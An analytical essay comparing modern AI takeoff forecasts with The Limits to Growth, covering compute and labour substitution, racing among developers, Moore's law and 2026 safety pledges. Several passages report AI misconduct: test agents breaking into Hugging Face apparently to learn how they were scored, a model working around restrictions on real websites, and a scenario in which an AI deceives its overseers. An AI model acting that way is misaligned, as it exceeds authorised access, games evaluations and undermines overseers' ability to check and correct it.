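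The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the Government Office for Science says they are not predictions. The findings still include a few predictions, such as that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". The most alarming finding is conditional, stating that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention". This finding is more careful than the first conclusion of *The Limits to Growth*.

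Another approach is to ask people what they expect, all things considered. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

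The experts also gave forecasts for three speeds of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and autonomous researchers can do years of work in months or days. The experts expected economic growth of only about 4 percent a year in this scenario, and the economists among them expected 3.5 percent. They thought the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop. Over twenty years, growth of 4 percent makes an economy 2.2 times as large, against 1.6 times at 2.5 percent. That difference is big, but 4 percent is far below the runaway growth that takeoff models can produce.

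Human responses may account for part of the gap. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. Economists who kept their overall forecasts close to past trends mentioned policy responses, along with slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. These forecasts therefore include human responses, but readers can't tell which ones, and two economists who both answer 3.5 percent may be assuming quite different laws.

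The survey captures some of this because it has separate questions about how six policies would change growth and employment. The experts surveyed disagree mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon it will come. This only weakly supports the suspicion that arguments over AI are often about how people will respond, because the economic effects depend on how easily AI replaces labour as well as on what governments do.

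### Where the 1972 objection applies

In the table, "calculated" means that the model works the decision out, and "set" means that the forecasters fix it.

| Forecast | Spending | AI doing AI research | Safety work | Regulation | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on thresholds | Set, in three versions | Absent | Absent | Left out, as stated | Absent |
| Full Takeoff Model | Partly calculated | Calculated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
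| *GATE* | Calculated | Indirect: automation raises output, which funds research | Outside the planner's goal | Users can alter settings to imitate it | Investors' beliefs, as an option |
| AI Futures Model | Set | Calculated | Set, in the August 2026 policy runs | Excluded from the main forecast, set in the policy runs | Absent |
| *AI 2027* | Written into the story | Written in | Written in, two ways | Written in, two ways | Written in, as an outcry |
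| Government Office for Science | Set by scenario | Set, through the pace of progress | Varied by scenario | Varied abroad, left out for the UK | Varied, through trust and use |
| Karger and colleagues | Respondent's judgement | Set by scenario | Respondent's judgement | Respondent's judgement, plus six policies | Respondent's judgement |

The economists' complaint about technical progress mostly doesn't apply to the takeoff models. Starr and Rudman wanted technology to have its own positive feedback loop, and these models include one, which is why they forecast such rapid progress. A critic today would have to argue instead that the loop is too strong or that something interrupts it.

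The objection still applies to a developer's decision to hold back. In the Full Takeoff Model and in the main forecast of the AI Futures Model, a company that can build a more capable system builds it. This is as much an assumption about behaviour as World3's fixed rate of reinvestment. Competition may make it a good assumption, but that needs evidence about how companies behave. The omission is most serious for safety work, because these models usually include it late or not at all, although in *AI 2027* the fate of humanity depends on it.

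A forecast can reasonably leave out government policy when it is written for the people who make that policy, as in Britain, or when the omission is stated next to the number, as it has been in the AI Futures Model's forecasts since August 2026. It becomes a mistake when readers take a date that assumes full-speed development as the expected date. Leaving out policy also weakens a forecast when the policy would change what the forecaster is counting. For example, a compute threshold could change the number of models just above it.

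### What plays the part of World3's limits

Like World3, the equation-based AI forecasts include limits, but these mainly limit growth itself. Epoch AI assumes in its median scenario that spending on the largest cluster triples every year until 2030, then grows by only 20 percent a year because power and chips run short. In Davidson's rough calculation, effective compute grows fivefold a year until the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips, then two and a half times a year. *GATE* includes limits on energy, the heat given off by computers, and the cost of expanding quickly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time a company needs to retrain its models whenever its methods improve, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

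Each of these slows AI down, but none causes a collapse. Underestimating substitution in 1972 led modellers to forecast disaster too early, whereas the same mistake now leads them to overstate the effect of chip and power shortages and forecast powerful AI too late.

The danger in *AI 2027* comes from a different limit, the speed at which people can check what their AI systems are doing. As research speeds up, the staff fall behind, and by the time they discover that the AI is deceiving them, it is already very capable. The scenario combines fast growth, a limit and a late response, as the MIT team's account of overshoot did. But nobody has quantified this limit, even as roughly as Meadows and colleagues did for pollution. Davidson listed a takeover by misaligned AI among the things his framework could not predict.

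The takeoff models calculate dates rather than a catastrophe, so critics can't attribute a predicted catastrophe to missing human responses. Even if nobody decides to slow down, those dates depend on whether developers can find substitutes for scarce chips, power and researchers.

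## Substitution around shortages of chips, power and researchers

Substitutes for scarce inputs delay the collapse in World3, but in an AI forecast they make powerful AI arrive sooner, along with any dangers it brings. The old objection that people respond to scarcity by finding substitutes therefore applies most strongly to forecasts that AI will stall for lack of chips, power or researchers. Those forecasts may still be right, because some inputs are hard to replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another.

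### A thousand times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose AI research has two equally important inputs: compute for experiments, and labour, human or artificial, to design the experiments and make sense of them. A company starts with one unit of each and makes progress at a speed of 1. Then AI systems take over the labour, and the company has 1,000 units of it while its compute stays at 1. Economists usually write the result as

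speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the speed is 1 divided by the average of 1/compute and 1/labour. The average of 1 and 0.001 is about a half, so the speed is about 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, and the speed is the square of the average of √compute and √labour. The average of 1 and 31.6 is 16.3, and its square is 266.

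| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of little more than two after a tenfold increase, but by a factor of more than a hundred after a thousandfold increase. Early gains from AI assistants are therefore weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

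A thousandfold increase is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. An AI system produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers. For comparison, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research.

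### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Four decades after his attack on World2, Nordhaus (2015) examined the idea that computing and AI will cross a boundary after which economic growth speeds up sharply. In that paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, he wrote that whether this happens depends on how well information can replace conventional inputs. The journal version (Nordhaus, 2021) contrasts this idea with the long tradition, beginning with Malthus, of asking whether resource depletion will slow or reverse growth.

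*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, describes a typical simulation. Labour supply is constant, technical change makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital takes a rising share of income.

A simplified version shows how slowly this happens. If information capital initially earns a tenth of all income, and nobody saves more to buy more of it, output grows by about 1 percent in the first year, 2.2 percent a year after fifty years, and 4.2 percent a year after a century.

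Nordhaus derived six trends that economic data should show if a singularity is approaching, and four of them were running in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when it should have been rising. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100.

These tests are now mainly of historical interest. They used economy-wide data from before AI systems did much research, and in the simplified version the acceleration would be hard to detect for decades. They also can't show what happens inside an AI company, where the work is far easier to automate than the average job. But Nordhaus identified the right parameter, and the later dispute is about its value in AI research.

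### What companies' spending reveals

Researchers at Epoch AI had no estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that value caps AI progress at roughly six times its present speed, however many artificial researchers are added. The cap would stop a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

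Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, disputed this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could change that ratio by several powers of ten. Factory data also show what happens when a firm hires more workers, but not what happens when its workers become cleverer or think faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best.

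Davidson's most interesting argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replied that the world's chips can run fewer of these than a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

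Davidson settled on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, at which compute would become a bottleneck only late in the process. This range depends a good deal on his judgement, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible. Someone who finds a ceiling of five times today's speed believable has little reason to accept the range, and Davidson acknowledged that a sceptic could take that position. He put the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent.

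Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' own choices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers, and a company responds by raising its compute per researcher by 20 percent, the elasticity is about 2. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour replace each other easily.

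When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The two estimates differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. Relative to wages, a unit of compute became much cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout, which suggests they were substituting toward it if its price was falling, but that they had little choice if its price was rising.

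It matters a great deal which measure is right, because if the elasticity is below one, an explosion on fixed compute requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier. In that case, a fixed human staff could have set off the explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied its ratio of one to three to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody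 outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

Even with an elasticity of one, the result depends on the weights given to compute and labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which leaves labour about one-third. A thousandfold increase in labour then speeds up research about 10 times, rather than the 32 times it would with equal weights. On the paper's rough figures, that is enough to stop the loop from sustaining itself.

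Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking how much AI must improve research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points, and efficiency has grown about as fast as the resources spent on research. Each point must therefore add about 1/6.5, or 15 percent, to research effort.

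Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at an average gain of 9 percent per point. Passing the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. But they also think the return on each point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current return.

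### Cheaper answers and newer chips

Companies are finding ways to do more with each chip. The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls every year, though estimates of how fast vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics benchmarks, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in earlier work by Epoch AI.

Falls of this size amount to more substitution than any mining company ever managed, but they apply to abilities that AI already has. They suggest that a company can soon serve last year's model with a fraction of the chips. Forecasters who expect a stall are usually thinking about next year's model, and these falls don't show that it will take fewer chips to develop.

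The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of 2.5 times a year. In 2023 it grew about 6 times, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may be slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

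Raw computing power is also a poor measure of how well a chip can run AI agents, because that depends on its memory and how fast it communicates with other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. A forecast that extended only the trend in computing power would have missed almost half of the growth.

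Companies are using this capacity to replace scarce researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents was doubling roughly every month. No company would move chips from experiments to agents on that scale unless it thought the agents' work was worth the experiments it gave up.

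### TasteVal: choosing experiments well

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, and so replaces compute with judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the programs. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

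Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard. It would typically need about 17 hours of chip time to match a score that took the expert 40, at around a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

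The result undermines the assumption that compute stays fixed at 1 in the two-input example. If better choices make each chip-hour as productive as 2.3 were before, then even with an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,000 units of labour, speed rises from 2.0 to 4.6. When an input is scarce and hard to replace, using it more efficiently raises speed by almost the same multiple as the efficiency gain.

More reasoning can also replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53 percent more. The margin of error includes no gain, but the estimated gain fits a broader pattern in which efficiency rose with the amount of reasoning.

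The test has important limits. It gives quick, reliable scores, which are seldom available in frontier research. When the experimenters withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of both models tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The final scores, which are not adjusted for how much compute a model used, show no acceleration and have doubled only about every fifteen months. The models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck, whereas the people who produced the strongest human runs allowed for luck.

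None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human submissions didn't contain one either, so the tasks may not call for invention, and the result doesn't prove that AI can only tune what people have already discovered.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better choice of experiments alone could keep progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip. The result still shows how much the date depends on a form of substitution that nobody had measured in this way before.

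### Where a shortage could still bite

AI companies may run short of money before they run short of ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. After three more years at that pace, Anthropic alone would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a finding from June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Investors can cover the gap for a while, but spending can't keep rising this fast for long. When it slows, efficiency would have to supply more of the growth.

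AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts of electricity, about as much as New York state. A national power shortage need not stop a company, because it can generate its own power, build where there is spare supply or buy chips that do more per watt. These remedies take time, however, and voters in many American towns have turned against new data centres. A three-year shortage would matter a great deal to a forecast of AI in 2029 but hardly at all to one for 2050.

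Gains in efficiency may also depend on the compute they are supposed to replace. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that better algorithms have raised efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If many improvements work only at large scale, a halt in the growth of training runs would also slow progress in algorithms, and substitution would weaken when companies most needed it. This seems the most serious argument for a stall, because it doesn't assume that companies are slow or unimaginative.

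Or AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes with equal costs, and AI makes one of them almost free. However much AI improves at that process, the total cost can't fall by more than half, which gives the limit of 2 in the first row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, and expect AI to improve fastest at work whose results are easy to check. The spurt lasts longer if AI then starts to make the other process cheaper too.

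None of these limits seems imminent. In an assessment of Anthropic summarised by Globaia, the evaluation organisation METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the twelve months from November 2026. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An experiment could do much to resolve the dispute. A company could randomly assign research teams to get twice the compute, twice the labour or both, and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomised compute budgets in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which managers estimate what each change would do for their teams. Only the developers can run either version, and they have published almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI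 labour.

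## How developers respond to forecasts and warnings

Those developers can also influence the outcome in a way that nobody in World3 could. In 1972 births, farming and investment depended on billions of people, few of whom read *The Limits to Growth*. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their leaders both read and write forecasts about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published one as an essay in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*, Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away.

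A developer who forecasts a danger from AI is partly forecasting his own conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Amodei can largely decide what Anthropic does about these things, which an outsider would have to guess.

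### Three responses, and the race among companies

If a company believes a warning, it can slow down, add safeguards, or speed up to stay ahead of rivals it trusts less. Safeguards usually cost the least, and a company can adopt them alone. A company that slows down loses income and perhaps staff, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk. Speeding up brings in money, and leaders who think they are more careful than their rivals can regard it as the safe choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls building AI too fast reckless, but worries that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

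In this example of what a warning can and can't change, two equal companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| The company's choice | If its rival slows | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning: slow | 3 | 1 |
| Before the warning: race | 4 | 2 |
| After the warning: slow | 3 | 1 |
| After the warning: race | 2.5 | 1.5 |

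Before the warning, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. The warning makes racing look more dangerous, so slowing becomes the better choice if the rival slows, but racing is still better if the rival races. Two companies that fully believe the warning may keep racing because neither trusts the other to slow down. Only a company that thought a race was worse than losing would slow down whatever its rival did.

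Forecasts of powerful AI usually describe a prize as well as a danger. If the prize raises the value of racing alone from 2.5 back to 4, it cancels the effect of the warning. In *AI 2027*, the leading company wins a large prize, though a real lead might be worth less. *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicts that researchers who change employers will keep taking ideas with them, which helps rivals catch up.

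Outsiders can look for different evidence of each response:

| Response | Evidence for it | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | A training run or release later than planned, or less compute for capability research | A public statement, or a delay with a technical cause |
| Safeguards | New tests, limits on access or outside inspectors, with the schedule unchanged | Measures the company had already planned |
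| Speeding up | Larger budgets, earlier releases or shorter testing than planned | Growth that was already on trend |

Interpreting any of this evidence requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done, which companies seldom publish. Timing helps separate responses to forecasts from responses to incidents. A company usually reacts to an incident within weeks or months, and often fixes the particular thing that went wrong.

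### How Moore's law became a schedule

The chip industry is the best-documented case of companies turning a forecast into a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, reaching 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him agreeing that such a forecast, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

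Moore's law had little influence on companies' plans at first. Moore told Mollick (2006) about the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Mollick also found that the law looked accurate partly because Moore and others kept revising it. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, popularised the law with a graph that had no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore had left them out because none came close to what manufacturers could have built.

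Competition made companies keep to the schedule. Japanese firms entered the market for memory chips in the late 1970s. For the generation of chips that stored 64 kilobits, most American companies tried ambitious new techniques and ran late. A few years earlier, their delays would have held up the whole generation. But the Japanese firms had improved an older design, and they reached the market almost two years ahead and took it over. After that, companies could not fall behind the expected pace, and trying to beat it was risky.

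Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, calls the law in this period a self-reinforcing expectation. Companies kept to the timetable because they believed their competitors would, though a different pace would probably have been more profitable for each of them if the others had gone slower. Similarly, the two companies in the example race because each expects the other to.

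In 1992 the industry began to write the schedule down at a workshop led by Moore. About 200 people from companies, universities and government set out what chipmaking would need over the next fifteen years. Many organisations then used this "roadmap" to plan their research and investment, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004). The 1994 edition assumed that chips would go on quadrupling in complexity every three years for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted this, but "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon". *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) reports that Moore promoted his law because Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed the materials and equipment in time.

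In the late 1990s chipmakers began introducing new manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. Flamm thought it might be impossible to tell how much the joint planning contributed. Suppliers may have sped up simply because the chipmakers' announced targets convinced them that everybody else would. The roadmap was less effective at slowing chipmakers down. Its 1999 edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but they ignored it and introduced the next generation in 2001, two years after the last.

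The chip industry's history is good evidence that a published schedule can keep competing companies moving at a fast pace. It is weaker evidence that a forecast can start a race, since Moore's was published more than a decade before competition put much pressure on companies to meet it. AI developers were already racing when *AI 2027* appeared, and its narrative about espionage and superintelligence is of little use for planning a factory. Projections of compute seem more likely to work as a roadmap, because chipmakers and power companies have to decide years in advance how much to build.

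### Saffron Huang's objection and the replies

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, thought *AI 2027* could still do harm. Shortly after its publication in April 2025, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she complained that the authors' forecasting credentials and smooth narrative made the scenario seem inevitable, and that they did little to show readers where they could change its course. A friend who worked on AI safety had found it depressing. Huang prefers to think of the future as something people construct, and wanted the authors to name the main drivers of AI progress and explain how people could redirect them.

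*AI 2027* anticipated part of this in a footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, which mentions forecasters who hope to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". According to Huang, Kokotajlo told her that he and his coauthors didn't expect to have that much influence. He thought recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default, and he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang found this reasonable but thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and she would have held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready.

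A reader who questioned the authors on Astral Codex Ten similarly complained that most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The authors promised a "playbook" for governments and AI companies. Their recommendations, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026, about fifteen months after the scenario.

Huang's objection involves two possible effects, and each needs its own evidence. A forecast may discourage people who could have prevented a disaster, and her friend and the Astral Codex Ten reader provide a little anecdotal evidence of that. It may also encourage developers to hurry. In a passage quoted in *Hyperstition*, Huang wrote that the authors' actions made scary outcomes "more likely to come to pass", but she named no company that had brought its plans forward after reading their work. Kokotajlo was probably wrong about the attention he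 would get, since the vice president read the scenario, but it is much less clear whether it changed anyone's decisions.

In the story, safety researchers let copies of an AI do their work without enough checks, even though they are the people who fear that the AI might turn against them. Huang also doubted that they would do this. If she is right, the story understates how cautious developers become when danger is close, which would be a case of sleepwalk bias.

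### The July break-in and the September statements

Developers had a chance to show such caution in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). It was a local and visible sign of a problem that could grow, like smoke beside a smelter.

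On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he did so because AI systems had begun to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He still thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because models then could not act as coherent agents. He compared studying the dangers of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria.

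This was a change from January, when Amodei already expected powerful AI within about two years. Semafor reported that he argued then that democracies had to move fast to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His forecast had been alarming for months before he called for a slowdown, so what he saw over the summer seems to have moved him more than the forecast did. Still, incidents worry people partly because of what they expect next, and Amodei's argument was about what a more capable swarm of agents might do. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned a few days earlier with a public warning.

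Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Nobody could have gathered the decision-makers of World3 in a day. But Isaac also reported that Musk's company had been increasing its spending on AI, and within the week *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown.

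In September's firmest promise, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. In the example, companies that believed the warning still raced because neither could trust the other to slow. Inspectors inside both companies could supply some of that trust, though their access wouldn't slow development by itself. Amodei also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If so, a company that slowed alone would lose less than the example assumes.

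### A lawsuit against slowing down together

On 18 September, six days after the statements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said companies needn't wait for a waiver before working on safety.

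Public statements made on the same day are weak evidence of a secret deal. But the suit makes it riskier for companies to negotiate a shared pace and a way to check it. Altman's answer applies better to safeguards, which a company can adopt by itself, than to a joint slowdown.

Antitrust law was less of an obstacle for the chipmakers. A 1984 law partly exempted registered American research consortia from antitrust rules, and Flamm thought it had undoubtedly helped make the roadmap possible. Chipmakers were cooperating to release better products sooner, whereas AI companies would be agreeing to release them later, which looks more like a cartel restricting supply. Flamm saw that a roadmap could also be used to restrict supply, and thought governments might one day have to reconsider where cooperation becomes collusion. The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November 2026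 for *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic's next response, in October, was another safeguard, adopted after an incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension closes one route to harm while training and releases continue as before. It came nearly three months after the Hugging Face break-in showed what agents under test could do once they reached the internet.

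The clearest change of pace came on 30 November, when Anthropic promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about Amodei's plan. He had earlier compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

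Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, researchers do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would in a little over nine with the new one. Each wait therefore delays research by less than five days. The pledge may do more good by exempting safety researchers, who can use the new model from the first day.

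Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, this would delay each model by 20 to 30 days, and rivals would have to wait as well. A company worried about losing a race would offer to wait briefly on its own and longer if everyone had to. So would a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much, and the offer alone can't show which of these Anthropic is. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's newly public shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect the measures to hurt the business much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

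The six-week delay is more substantial, but Anthropic could make up some of it. The company's compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year, or about 17 percent every six weeks, so a run that starts in January could be larger than the one planned for November, unless the company also limits the run's size.

The companies kept releasing models through the autumn. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. These releases don't prove that the September statements were empty, because the companies may have done most of the training before then. It is also too soon to judge the statements by spending, because Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic covers only July to September, and companies commit to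 chips and data centres long before they use them. OpenAI did say it would hold off on selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. This eases one pressure to grow quickly, but it doesn't commit the company to a slower pace.

The training runs of early 2027 will be a better test of whether the leaders meant what they said, because the companies will have planned them after September. If Anthropic starts in January with a run no larger than planned, and its rivals also start later than planned, that would be good evidence of a slowdown. If the rivals keep to their old dates, Anthropic will have a reason to shorten its next delay.

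## How governments and the public respond, and how fast

A company that would slow down if its rivals did too could benefit from a law that makes all of them slow down. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no such law by early December 2026, though governments and voters had taken many other measures. Some of these affect only what outsiders know about AI development, so they give forecasters no reason to change their dates unless somebody acts on that knowledge. Others could slow the training or release of models, or reduce the supply of chips, power and building land that forecasters assume will be available when they project compute.

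### Making companies disclose

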